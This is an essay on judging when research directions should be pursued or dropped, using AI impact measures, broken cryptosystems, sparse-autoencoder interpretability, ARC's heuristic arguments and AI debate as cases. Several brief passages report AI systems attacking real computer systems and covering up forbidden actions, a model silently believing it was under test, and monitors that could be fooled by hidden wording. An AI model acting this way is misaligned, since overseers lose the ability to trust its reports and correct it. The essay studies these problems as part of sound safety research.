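Turner's estimates from about this time were optimistic on some points. He gave a 65% chance that some version of AUP solves the side-effect problem for an extremely wide range of real tasks, as long as the AI is less capable than people. He gave a 70% chance to the conjecture that AIs with bad goals cause catastrophes mainly by seeking power and, if that is true, an 85% chance that an agent that really did avoid gaining power would prevent catastrophe. Together, these last two estimates imply about a 60% chance that both claims are true. He was less confident that the idea could be formalized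 simply, and gave only a 25% chance that any simple formula for avoiding catastrophe exists.

### Why the work slowed

Research on impact measures continued past 2020. Krakovna and others proposed a penalty based on the agent's ability to carry out possible future tasks, and in 2022 another group published a penalty based on distance from a baseline. In 2023, Naiff and Goel found that researchers had paid very little attention to what happens when an AI's picture of the world changes or when the AI tampers with it, although a penalty that the AI computes for itself depends on that picture. They proposed re-examining the existing schemes for an AI whose picture is imperfect. They also suggested that developers might avoid having to define impact, at least at first, by having people rate the impact of an AI's actions and training a model on the ratings.

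But the two most prominent researchers had lost interest. Krakovna wrote in a comment to Turner that impact measures were "not super useful for alignment", except for clearing up confusion, and that she had moved on. Turner had come to think that impact measures might suit small deployments, such as a warehouse robot whose mistakes people can correct, but he was not optimistic about using them to restrain very advanced AI. His work on impact had led him to a mathematical theory of why seeking power is useful for many goals, and then to other subjects.

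Looking back in October 2024, Turner gave a reason unrelated to any flaw in AUP. In 2018 he had expected advanced AI to come from reinforcement learning and robotics, with agents that take their instructions too literally. Instead it came from models that learn human language and concepts. He thought a robot built on such a model would be unlikely to smash vases to clean a room faster, though it might break one by accident. He could still imagine AUP helping AI agents recognize when to check with a person before a drastic step, but he thought simply asking them to check might be enough.

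Turner may be too optimistic about that last point, since an AI that understands what people want does not necessarily do it. But his account is still good evidence about why he stopped. Lack of money does not seem to have been the cause, at least at first, because the Long-Term Future Fund was still supporting him during the SafeLife work.

The counterexamples explain why the schemes changed. Researchers changed the baseline in response to interference, changed it again in response to offsetting, and began penalizing gains in response to the disabled off-switch. The counterexamples mattered less in ending the work, because researchers had repaired most of those that came from the baseline, and the same people went on to run their most ambitious experiment. The main exception is the subagent construction, which remains unrepaired and applies to every measure that penalizes an agent for gaining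 abilities of its own. It is therefore a strong reason not to rely on AUP to restrain a capable AI. Neither Krakovna nor Turner mentions it in these explanations, although it may have contributed to their doubts.

Shah's trade-off probably did more to lower people's hopes. It persuaded several researchers that a measure without human values would be either unsafe or too restrictive for important tasks, and both Krakovna's response and Naiff and Goel's idea of learning impact from ratings give up strict independence from values. But Turner knew the argument in 2018 and continued for years, so it was not decisive. By the researchers' own accounts, the largest cause was a change in priorities, as they came to think that even a good impact measure would contribute little to the most important problems. That judgment depends on what kind of AI people build, so critics overstate the evidence when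 they cite impact measures as a refuted direction.

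## Cryptographic directions that were broken repeatedly

Impact measures are a poor test of how to read counterexamples, because researchers left the direction for reasons other than counterexamples and nobody knows whether it could have succeeded. Cryptography is a better test, because its researchers publish schemes for others to attack and the outcomes of some directions are known. Knapsack encryption mostly died out after repeated breaks. Researchers achieved the goal of program obfuscation after seven years of broken candidates. The best-known isogeny-based scheme was broken over a weekend in 2022, but research on isogeny-based cryptography continued.

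### An easy puzzle in disguise

In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the owner of a secret key can decrypt it. Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman based one of the first such systems on the knapsack problem, which is to find which weights in a list of whole numbers add up to a given total. When Odlyzko surveyed the field in *The Rise and Fall of Knapsack Cryptosystems*, the best general method known took about n·2^(n/2) steps for n weights, which is far too many to be practical for n = 100.

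The receiver has to solve the puzzle too, so the receiver starts with an easy one and disguises it. A list of weights is *superincreasing* if each weight is larger than the sum of all the earlier ones. A small example shows how the system works:

1. The receiver picks the secret weights 2, 3, 7, 14 and 30, which add up to 56.
2. The receiver also picks a secret modulus larger than this sum, say 61, and a secret multiplier, say 17.
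3. Multiplying each weight by 17 and keeping the remainder after division by 61 gives 34, 51, 58, 55 and 22. The receiver publishes these, normally in shuffled order.
4. To send the message 10110, the sender adds the first, third and fourth public weights and transmits 34 + 58 + 55 = 147.
5. The receiver multiplies 147 by 18, which undoes the multiplication by 17 because 17 × 18 = 306 leaves a remainder of 1. The result leaves a remainder of 23.
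6. Now the puzzle is easy. The weight 30 is too big for 23, 14 fits and leaves 9, 7 fits and leaves 2, 3 is too big, and 2 fits exactly. The message is 10110.

The system could run more than 100 times faster than RSA, its main competitor, but experts were suspicious from the start because it was easy to design a knapsack system that looked good but was insecure. For instance, if each secret weight is exactly twice the one before, subtracting twice each public weight from the next repeatedly gives the negative of the secret modulus. Researchers broke several knapsack systems in the late 1970s.

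### Shamir's break and what followed

Adi Shamir broke the basic Merkle–Hellman system in April 1982. In the example, multiplying the public weight 34 by 18 gives ten times 61 plus the small secret weight 2, so 10/34 is very close to 18/61, or 0.2951. The fractions 15/51 and 17/58, whose denominators are also public weights, are close to it too. Fractions with such denominators are rarely this close together by chance, and with numbers of realistic size, usually only one set of numerators brings them this close. Shamir saw that a recent theorem by Hendrik Lenstra could be used to find these numerators in polynomial time.

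The attacker does not need the receiver's key, because any multiplier and modulus whose ratio lies between about 0.2942 and 0.2954 will work. For example, multiplying by 23 modulo 78 turns the public weights into 2, 3, 8, 17 and 38, which is also a superincreasing sequence, and turns the transmitted total from 147 into 27. Since 27 is 17 + 8 + 2, the attacker reads the message as 10110.

A month later, dhp (1982) passed on the news to an online discussion group in *Knapsack Code Broken*. Variations of the code still seemed secure, but some cryptographers were asking whether these would be broken next. In 1984, Ernest Brickell broke one such variation, in which Merkle and Hellman had proposed repeating the disguise with several moduli. *Cryptanalytic Attacks on the Multiplicative Knapsack Cryptosystem* (Odlyzko, 1984) broke both a signature scheme by Shamir and variants of a Merkle–Hellman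 system that used products. These attacks exploited the same weakness, that modular multiplication does not fully hide the easy puzzle underneath.

Another kind of attack did not depend on any hidden puzzle. A *lattice* is the set of all vectors that one can make by adding and subtracting some given vectors any number of times. In the example, the attacker writes down six vectors, one for each public weight and one for the total:

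(1,0,0,0,0,−34), (0,1,0,0,0,−51), (0,0,1,0,0,−58), (0,0,0,1,0,−55), (0,0,0,0,1,−22), (0,0,0,0,0,147).

Adding the first, third, fourth and last vectors gives (1,0,1,1,0,0), which is the message followed by a zero. This vector is much shorter than most others in a lattice built from large weights. *Lattice reduction*, a fast procedure due to László Lovász, searches for short vectors and often finds this one.

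The attack works best at low *density*, the number of weights divided by their size in bits. Merkle and Hellman's usual choice of 100 weights of about 200 bits has a density of 0.5. The early attacks covered densities below 0.6463, and Brian LaMacchia, posting as bal (1993), reported that he and his co-authors had raised the limit to about 0.9408. Both limits assume that the attacker can find the shortest vector in a lattice. Nobody could guarantee that, though lattice reduction did far better in practice than its proven bounds. Above a density of 1, two messages can produce the same total, so designers had only the densities between about 0.94 and 1 left to use.

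Nobody ever proved the whole family insecure. Odlyzko wrote that essentially all the proposed systems had been broken, but he listed exceptions. One of the most attractive was the system in Chor and Rivest's *A Knapsack-Type Public Key Cryptosystem Based on Arithmetic in Finite Fields*, which built its weights from logarithms in a finite field and had no superincreasing list to hide. With the suggested parameters its density is about 1.08, and it avoids ambiguity by allowing only certain messages. Serge Vaudenay broke it for those parameters in 1998. Most cryptographers had moved on from knapsacks long before then, because of the family's track record and because two attacks together covered nearly everything anyone had tried.

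Attackers broke the schemes by finding short vectors in lattices. Odlyzko advised designers to assume that attackers could find shortest vectors efficiently, but the leading encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers now depend on this being infeasible in much larger lattices.

### Obfuscation after an impossibility proof

An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it still works but nobody can understand it. Ideally, having the rewritten code would be no more useful than being able to run the program on chosen inputs, a standard called a virtual black box. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2001) proved that this ideal is impossible.

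The proof uses two programs built around two secret strings, α and β, of 100 bits each:

- C outputs β if its input is α, and 0 otherwise.
- D takes another program as its input, runs it on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise.

Someone who has the code of both programs can run D on C's code and get 1. Replacing C with Z, a program that always outputs 0, gives 0 instead. Someone who can only run the programs on chosen inputs cannot tell C from Z without guessing the secret string α, and a million guesses succeed with a probability of about 1 in 10²⁴. The code therefore reveals something that running the programs does not. Obfuscating C does not hide it, because the obfuscated C still outputs β on input α, so D still outputs 1. The argument applies to every obfuscator, including ones nobody has thought of. Joining C and D into a single program completes the basic proof.

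The theorem rules out an obfuscator that hides *every* program this well, but it might still be possible to hide many particular programs. In the same work, Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, *indistinguishability obfuscation* (iO). It requires only that if two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, nobody can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. C and Z give different outputs on α, so this requirement doesn't cover them, and the impossibility proof does not apply to iO.

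There was even reason to think that no similar proof could easily rule out indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). An obfuscator with unlimited time could replace each program with the alphabetically first program of the same size that does the same thing, which hides the original perfectly. If P = NP, a computer could do this quickly. So a proof that efficient iO is impossible would also solve a major open problem in mathematics by showing that P and NP differ.

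### Seven years of broken candidates

Sanjam Garg, Craig Gentry and others published the first serious candidate for indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) in 2013. It relied on a new tool called a *multilinear map*, which lets people add and multiply hidden numbers up to a fixed number of times and then learn only whether the result is zero. Several research groups proposed ways to build such maps, all based on new, untested assumptions.

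The attacks exploited the zero test. Put simply, whenever the hidden result was zero, the test also revealed a multiple of a secret factor. If three tests reveal 91, 119 and 161, anyone can work out that the factor is 7. In 2015, Jung Hee Cheon and colleagues used zeros to recover all the secrets of one of the maps. Its designers repaired it, and attackers broke the repaired version within about a year. Obfuscation candidates reveal fewer useful zeros than other uses of the maps, so the early attacks did not break all of them. In 2016, Eric Miles, Amit Sahai and Mark Zhandry found a way to combine the revealed numbers to distinguish the obfuscations of two equivalent programs, and it worked against several candidates.

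Meanwhile, theorists were reducing how many hidden numbers an obfuscator has to multiply together. Huijia Lin showed in 2016 that a fixed number is enough, and she and others soon reduced it to five and then three. An obfuscator that multiplies only two together doesn't need the untested maps, because *pairings*, which cryptographers had used and studied for many years, can multiply two hidden numbers.

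Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020) proved in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* that iO exists if four assumptions hold, all of which other researchers had studied for other purposes. One concerns pairings, two concern solving equations with random errors in them, and the last concerns a very simple generator of random-looking bits. The generator needs more than one multiplication, so they publish its seed with a few random errors added. Most of the computation can then use the public version, and a pairing is enough to correct the rare mistakes. Lin (2021), in a talk with the same title, reported that three assumptions were enough.

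The result is a success only in theory. In *Obfuscation*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) puts the running time of such constructions above λ¹⁰, where λ is a security parameter of around 100, so they take at least 10²⁰ steps. He hopes that shortcuts will reduce the running time, or that people will get better at judging which of the new assumptions behind faster constructions are safe.

### A break that stopped at a hint

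An elliptic curve is a curve, such as y² = x³ + x, whose points can be added. An *isogeny* is a map between two such curves that respects the addition. Isogenies link certain curves, called supersingular, into an enormous network. Finding a path between two given curves in this network appears to be very hard, even for a quantum computer.

In 2011, David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed SIDH, a way for two people to agree on a secret key. Alice and Bob each walk a secret path from the same public curve and publish the curve where they end up. Each then has to repeat their own path starting from the other's curve. They need a hint to do this, so each also publishes where their secret path sends two agreed points. SIKE, the encryption method built on SIDH, advanced to the fourth round of the US government's contest for post-quantum standards on July 5, 2022.

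Before the month was over, Castryck and Decru, in *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*, showed how to recover the secret path from the hint:

1. Guess the first few steps of Bob's path.
2. Use the published points to build a map that starts from a pair of curves, treated as one two-dimensional object.
3. Check whether the map ends at another pair. If the guess is right, it must, by a theorem that Ernst Kani proved in 1997. If the guess is wrong, it almost certainly will not, since only about 10/p of the possible end points are pairs, where p is a prime of 434 bits or more.
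4. Keep the right guess and go on to the next steps.

The smallest SIKE setting allows about 3¹³⁷ paths, but an attacker who can test a path piece by piece needs only hundreds of guesses. The attack broke this setting in about ten minutes on one processor core and the largest in little more than three hours. Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, took under five minutes to solve a challenge for which Microsoft had offered $50,000.

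Earlier attacks had already used the hint against SIDH with unbalanced parameters and against people who reused their keys. On July 30, Jao (2022), in *Key recovery attack on SIDH*, called the new result legitimate and mentioned a possible repair, which was to use a starting curve whose inner structure nobody knows. He added that "attacks always get better, never worse". Damien Robert soon extended the attack to any starting curve and to higher-dimensional versions of SIDH. Other researchers proposed a variant that disguises the hint, but Castryck and Decru call it impractical.

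The attack did not break schemes that keep these extra points out of the public data. CSIDH, another way to agree on a key, does not need them because the order of its steps does not matter, so Alice and Bob reach the same curve anyway. SQIsign, a signature scheme, does not publish them either. In *SIDHへの鍵復元攻撃について*, a talk given on August 4, within a week of the attack, Onuki (小貫, 2022) explained that the isogeny problem with extra points was broken but the plain isogeny problem was not.

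Designers then used the attack to build new schemes. It lets anyone who knows how a map acts on a few points reconstruct the entire map, so a complicated map can be stored compactly. In *A Direct Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, Luciano Maino, Chloe Martindale and others were already aiming for methods fast enough to have constructive uses. SQIsignHD, published in 2023, uses the technique to check signatures. FESTA, an encryption scheme from the same year, hides the images of the points so that only the intended receiver can uncover them and run the attack to decrypt the message.

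### Three low points compared

The table shows how the three directions looked at their worst, judged by what people knew then.

| | Knapsacks, 1984 | Obfuscation, 2016 | Isogenies, August 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the attack carry over to new variants? | Yes, to almost all of them | Yes, after some rework for each | Yes, to schemes that publish the hint |
| Did it depend on a removable feature? | Only in part, since low-density attacks needed no hidden puzzle | Perhaps, if products of two hidden numbers could be made to suffice | Yes, and other schemes already lacked it |
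| Was there a weaker or different goal worth having? | Little need, because RSA worked | iO itself was already the weaker goal, and it had many uses | Signatures, and slower key agreement |
| What happened later? | Mostly abandoned | Achieved in theory in 2020 | Still active |

An attack that keeps working on new variants is a bad sign for the family, but all three directions faced such attacks and only one died. The attacks were good reason not to design another disguised superincreasing list, another obfuscator with many-level maps, or another SIDH. They provided little evidence about schemes without those features.

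Whether the attacks relied on a removable feature was more informative. For isogenies, anyone could check this in days by looking at which schemes publish the points. For obfuscation, it took insight. The attacks were all on the multilinear maps, while the proofs that such maps could be used to build obfuscators remained valid, so researchers knew which part to replace. Knapsack designers could remove the superincreasing list, as Chor and Rivest did, but they still faced an attack on knapsacks in general.

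A weaker goal affects whether people keep trying more than whether they will succeed. Sahai, one of the three researchers who built iO in 2020, counted over 100 papers on what it would make possible, many written before anyone knew how to build it. Knapsack cryptosystems offered mainly speed. These are only three cases, though, and anyone sorting them today knows how they ended. In 2016 an observer could reasonably have taken the same row of the table as a reason to give up on obfuscation.

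### Hardness results of 2026

All three directions depend on certain problems being hard, and faster algorithms for several such problems appeared in 2026. OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that the logic puzzle 3-SAT takes exponential time. The blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the new running time as roughly 2^(n·log log n/√(log n)) for n variables. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives an algorithm for some versions of learning with errors (LWE), one of the equation problems behind the 2020 construction of iO. Its running time is about 2^(n/ln ln n).

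Neither algorithm refutes the "subexponential hardness" that Jain and colleagues assume, although both are called subexponential. Their proof needs only that attacks taking time 2 to the power nᶜ fail for some fixed c above zero. For n = 1,000,000 and c = ½, that exponent is 1,000, while n/ln ln n is about 381,000. The 3-SAT algorithm applies directly to their bit generator, because each output bit depends on only a few bits of the seed, but it too is far slower than the attacks the proof needs to rule out.

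Pairings are harder to judge. kjfriedo reports in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* that researchers in Bochum used the refutation to find a subexponential attack on elliptic-curve logarithms. Cryptographers had known of such attacks on curves with pairings for decades, so this alone does not contradict the assumption. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had found mathematical weaknesses in some widely used cryptography, but they did not identify the cryptography. Outsiders therefore cannot yet tell whether pairings are affected.

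*The supersingular isogeny problem in time and memory p^(1/3+o(1))* (Wesolowski, 2026) gives a faster attack on the plain isogeny problem, which SQIsign relies on and the 2022 break of SIDH did not affect. The attack takes about p^(1/3) steps, while the best earlier general attack took about p^(1/2). For a 256-bit prime, this reduces 2¹²⁸ steps to about 2⁸⁵, ignoring smaller factors, but the attack also needs about that much memory. Udovenko (2026), in *Solving the supersingular isogeny problem in time p^(2/5+o(1))*, proved a slightly weaker result without unproven assumptions. Designers can respond by using larger primes, which would not have made SIDH secure.

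Lattice cryptography is a case whose outcome is not yet known. In November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on certain lattices with extra algebraic structure, the kind used in the new US standards. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a review by a group of cryptographers, the attack exploits this structure, and Anthropic found no better quantum attack on mainstream unstructured systems. The standards are safe from the attack for now, since even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break them. If this case follows the pattern of SIDH, the damage will be limited to structured lattices, and designers can switch to unstructured ones, which are slower. The iO construction already uses unstructured lattices.

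### Where the comparison with alignment is weak

A cryptographic break can be demonstrated, as when Castryck and Decru published code that anyone with a computer could run to recover a key. A counterexample to an alignment scheme usually describes an AI that does not exist, so people have to argue about whether the failure would happen. The effect of removing a feature is also harder to check in alignment. Cryptographers can take the hint out of a scheme and see that the attack no longer has the input it needs. If a builder takes human labels out of a scheme for eliciting latent knowledge, people can only reason about whether the human simulator would return in another form.

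Cryptographers also know exactly what they have failed to achieve. The black-box ideal was defined precisely enough for them to prove it impossible and to see that iO was a different, weaker goal. Alignment researchers rarely define "safe" or "honest" this exactly, so they may adopt a weaker goal without anyone noticing.

Tests that take little effort also produce a much larger record. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026) used AI agents to search for weaknesses in published schemes and confirmed breaks in eight constructions. Each flaw was in how the designers had built on a hard problem, not in the problem itself. They also reported three targets that the agents could not break. Critics of alignment schemes seldom report such failures. CIRG wants AI companies to publish what they attacked, what they failed to break and how much effort they put in. Readers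 could then estimate how strongly a scheme's survival counts as evidence of its security. Alignment schemes have no comparable record, and an AI clever enough to defeat one might have reason to hide its success.

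## Deciding whether to continue, pause or abandon a direction

A research team mostly has to decide how to spend the next year, rather than settle the critics' question of whether a direction is doomed. It can have good reason to leave a direction that may well contain a workable scheme.

Suppose the team has time for ten attempts in a year. Direction A has a 47% chance of containing a workable scheme, and if it contains one, each attempt has only a 1 in 200 chance of finding it. Direction B has a 20% chance of containing one, and each attempt would have a 1 in 20 chance of finding it. A year's work therefore has a 2.3% chance of success in A and an 8% chance in B. The team should choose B, even though B is less likely to contain a workable scheme. It doesn't need an impossibility result to justify leaving A. If a scheme from A would be worth four times as much as one from B, the team should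 choose A instead. The leading researchers on impact measures left that direction mainly because of a comparison of this kind.

### Accepting a theory and working on it

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished *accepting* a theory (treating it as if it were true) from *pursuing* it (working on it). He thought scientists should accept theories from the tradition with the best overall record of solving problems, but can reasonably pursue a tradition that is solving problems faster, even if its overall record is still worse. Galileo's physics, for example, was promising enough to be worth pursuing even though it at first explained far less than Aristotle's.

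Suppose one alignment direction handles 12 of 20 known test cases but hasn't solved a new one in three years, while another handles four and solved all of them last year. By Laudan's rule, someone who had to rely on one of them today should choose the older direction, and someone with a year to work on one could choose the newer. The rule can make new directions look more promising than they are, though, because researchers often solve the easy cases first.

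Accepting an alignment scheme might mean using it to decide whether a new model is safe to release. A single worst-case counterexample can be reason enough not to use it this way, but it is a much weaker reason to stop working on the scheme, since further work might fix the problem.

### Lakatos, Feyerabend and the missing time limit

Lakatos, who described monster-barring, also proposed a way to judge a whole direction, or "research programme", by its record. Supporters of a programme refuse to give up its hard core of ideas, but they change the surrounding assumptions when something goes wrong. The programme is *progressive* if these changes lead to new predictions and some of them come true. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict that a comet would return around the end of 1758, and it did. A programme is *degenerating* if its supporters only explain failures after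 the fact.

A repair to an alignment proposal is progressive if it solves problems its designers did not have in mind. The stability condition in AI debate arguably qualifies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced it to close a gap in one protocol, and Li and colleagues later found that the same quantity sets a minimum on the number of human judgments any protocol of that kind needs. This was a new result about a whole family of schemes, though it didn't make debate work on fragile arguments.

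Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos's contrast gives no practical advice without a time limit. A degenerating programme may recover, so a scientist who has waited ten years can always decide to wait one more. Lakatos's own historical examples included a case like this. In 1815 William Prout proposed that every element's atomic weight is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine's is about 35.5, and better measurements did not bring it closer to a whole number. About a century later, scientists learned that chlorine is a mixture of atoms, roughly three quarters with weight 35 and the rest with weight 37, which average 35.5.

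Lakatos replied that a scientist may rationally stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it, as long as the scientist admits its poor record and the risk of continuing. But he thought that journals should generally reject the resulting papers and that foundations should refuse to fund the work, though he did not specify when funding should stop.

Alignment researchers may face a deadline they don't set. If someone builds a dangerous AI before an alignment scheme is ready, the scheme comes too late for that AI. Nobody knows when that deadline would fall, but it makes waiting another year harder to justify than it was for Prout's supporters.

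### Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

A language model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers called activations. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite each list as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Researchers hoped that each item, called a latent, would stand for one concept people can understand.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained why Google DeepMind's interpretability team was lowering the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They reasoned that SAEs should already make something new possible if they will eventually help with ambitious goals, such as detecting a deceptive model. The team looked for a task that other people cared about, that had an objective score, and on which SAEs might have an advantage.

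The researchers chose to detect whether a user wants to do harm. Some harmful prompts contained a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around a model's safeguards. Some harmless prompts contained alarming text, but the user asked only how many words it had. The researchers trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. They compared SAEs with a *linear probe*, a simple detector that multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results.

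The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. A detector that used a single SAE latent could not even fit the training prompts. With about 20 latents it fitted them, but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data, an obvious repair, closed only about half the gap. A linear probe given only the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse on the new prompts, so the SAE was probably discarding relevant information.

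Smith and colleagues called these results disheartening but not enough on their own to justify a change of direction. Other groups had found similar problems. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, matched several apparent successes of SAEs with simpler methods. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the researchers tried hard to find a strong method to compare them with. The DeepMind team argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, people should not have to search so hard for tasks where SAEs outperform other methods.

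Smith and colleagues paused this research direction but kept SAEs as a tool for exploring puzzling behavior, and SAEs had already helped them find flaws in their own data set. They wrote that it is extremely hard to tell fundamental problems from fixable ones. They could imagine returning to the direction if someone made significant progress on the core problems or if they had an especially important and workable idea.

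Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment did not test the main claims about SAEs. Even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce better detectors, because a detector that relies on a few concepts need not generalize better than one that relies on many. This is a good objection to concluding that SAEs fail to find a model's concepts, but a weaker one to the team's decision, which was about whether SAEs were useful enough to justify spending so much time on them.

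Later evidence bears more directly on the claims Marks had in mind. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of four leading SAE designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of those features. An SAE can therefore reproduce activations fairly well and still miss most of the features researchers want it to find, though real models may differ from the artificial data.

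By December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had gone further, announcing in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was moving away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole models. The team now picks problems that need to be solved to get from today's AI to a safe outcome, and measures its progress on test tasks.

### Anthropic's turn to nearer-term work

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team tried to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. A commenter on the company's earlier post *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* contrasted this with DeepMind's approach, saying that DeepMind judged sparse autoencoders by their immediate usefulness while Anthropic treated them as a step toward a much larger goal. The commenter admitted that this was a caricature.

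Anthropic's priorities have since changed too. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now favors work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. But most of his reasons concern what the company needs now:

- People can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, but models increasingly think without writing their thoughts down. Claude Mythos 5.2 solves problems without written reasoning much better than earlier Claude models did.
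- AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time.
- Developers want to predict how training will affect a model's alignment.

The team also had an alternative that was producing results, translating activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together, one to describe an activation in words and the other to reconstruct the activation from that description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention it.

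This training does not directly reward true descriptions. The two copies could in principle hide information in the wording, an objection the breaker raised to similar entries in the ELK contest. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools of this kind, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

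Lindsey's argument for the change would hold even if full explanation were certain to succeed in ten years, because the company has to investigate incidents this year.

### Two groups that kept going

After the ELK report, the Alignment Research Center kept its aim but changed the kind of scheme it worked on. In 2022 it turned to *heuristic arguments*, which estimate a quantity from the structure of a system. The estimate can change when someone notices more structure. Suppose two safety filters each miss one dangerous request in 1,000. If we first treat them as independent, we estimate that together they miss only one in a million. If someone notices that both filters rely on the same word list, the estimate has to rise.

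The center hoped to use heuristic arguments to explain why a model behaves as it does. In the SmartVault example, an explanation of the safe-looking footage in training would include the fact that the diamond is really there. If a new plan produces the same footage for a different reason, developers could flag the plan without a reporter that answers questions. The center calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. Its later plan to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe also relies on heuristic arguments.

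In 2025 David Matolcsi published *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a series of posts with separate parts on finding explanations, mechanistic anomaly detection and estimating low probabilities. This division is useful because some objections affect more of the agenda than others. A problem specific to anomaly detection may not affect probability estimation, but if researchers cannot find the explanations, they lose the basis for both applications.

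Other theorists still think the direction deserves work. Resolution, a nonprofit that Geoffrey Irving and others launched in 2026, lists heuristic arguments among the areas it is excited about and describes the Alignment Research Center as scaling up. It also notes that the research has produced conjectures in complexity theory, which people or methods from other parts of the field might settle. The center could then learn whether parts of its plan are sound without first building a complete scheme.

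Resolution is an example of continuing after counterexamples, since Irving is one of the inventors of AI debate. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the organization will receive $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on its hiring and need for computing power. The money is for making progress on alignment or finding evidence and obstacles that show why it is hard.

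Debate is still on the list of research areas, under "scalable oversight", with amplification and other methods. But Resolution planned to begin with only some of the listed areas, depending on which research directors join, so being listed does not guarantee debate its own team. In its launch post, Resolution calls the projects "bets" and says that all of them could fail. It also says that debate would be useless if honest debate is the best strategy in theory but practical training never reaches it.

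Irving divides the safety of debate into two questions. The first is whether the answer would be safe if people checked every branch of an argument, instead of the one branch that the debaters select, even if their judgments contained errors. The second is whether training for debate leads to an answer like that one. If all the judges share a bias, the answer may be unsafe even when every branch is checked. This is a practical concern. *London Alignment Workshop 2026* reports that Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute found that debate can backfire when debaters exploit judges' systematic biases.

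Resolution argues for continuing because partial successes can fill each other's gaps. For example, a theory of how networks learn might show which debate strategies training will reach, while debate supplies the training signal the theory lacks. Criticizing debate on its own doesn't answer this argument. But supporters of almost any direction could make the same argument, so it needs actual examples of one area filling a gap in another. The conditional part of the grant doesn't test this, because it depends on hiring and computing needs, not on results.

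### A procedure for deciding

These decisions suggest four steps.

1. *Write down in advance what result would end the work.* Smith and colleagues chose a task and a strong competitor for SAEs. A debate team might write, "We will stop if, after two years, honest debaters win fewer than 90% of debates against opponents trained to use obfuscated arguments." The team should also ask whether a good scheme could fail the test, as Marks did. If it could, the test can still show that a tool isn't useful yet, but it cannot show that the idea behind it is wrong.
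2. *Check whether repairs solve anything beyond the case that prompted them.* A critic can keep ten counterexamples secret while the builder works on an eleventh. A repair that also handles four of the ten is progress in Lakatos's sense. A repair that handles none of them and adds a new assumption is a warning sign, especially if it is the third in a row.
3. *Ask whether the schemes that remain still serve the original aim.* Suppose a team wants to use debate to supervise AI research, and only a fifth of the important questions there have stable arguments. Even a flawless protocol would then leave four fifths of the questions to another method. That may be acceptable if the team can tell in advance which questions belong to the fifth.
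4. *Compare the direction with the alternatives.* These should include simple methods that nobody finds exciting, such as linear probes. The team should also compare what one more researcher would add to each direction, because the tenth person on a crowded project may contribute less than the first on a neglected one.

If the stopping result occurs, the team can pause the direction or abandon it. In a pause, the team keeps its data and software usable and writes down what would lead it to resume. A pause makes sense when the main obstacle might disappear for outside reasons, such as better models or cheaper computing. If the repairs have stopped solving new cases and the remaining schemes no longer serve the aim, the team has little to preserve by pausing.

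A stopping rule can be wrong, and a team may learn something that makes its rule irrelevant. If the team changes the rule, it should publish the old and new versions together and explain why it made the change. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the new rule is a better test or just an excuse to continue.

### Stopping too early and stopping too late

Interpretability researchers may have abandoned one direction too early. They first tried to understand networks by studying individual neurons, but many stopped because neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that networks use the same neurons for unrelated concepts when they have more concepts to represent than neurons. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were meant to separate those concepts.

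Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that he and others misread that evidence. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in which an image model seemed to store its concept of a car among unrelated dog neurons. They published no other circuit like it, and he knows of none. He now thinks the network wasn't storing the concept there, because no later part of the network reads it back out of those neurons. In a 2023 project at OpenAI, at most about 1.7% of a language model's neurons seemed interpretable. Using better tools on a newer model, Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of the cases examined have one main job, where a neuron's positive and negative activity count as separate cases.

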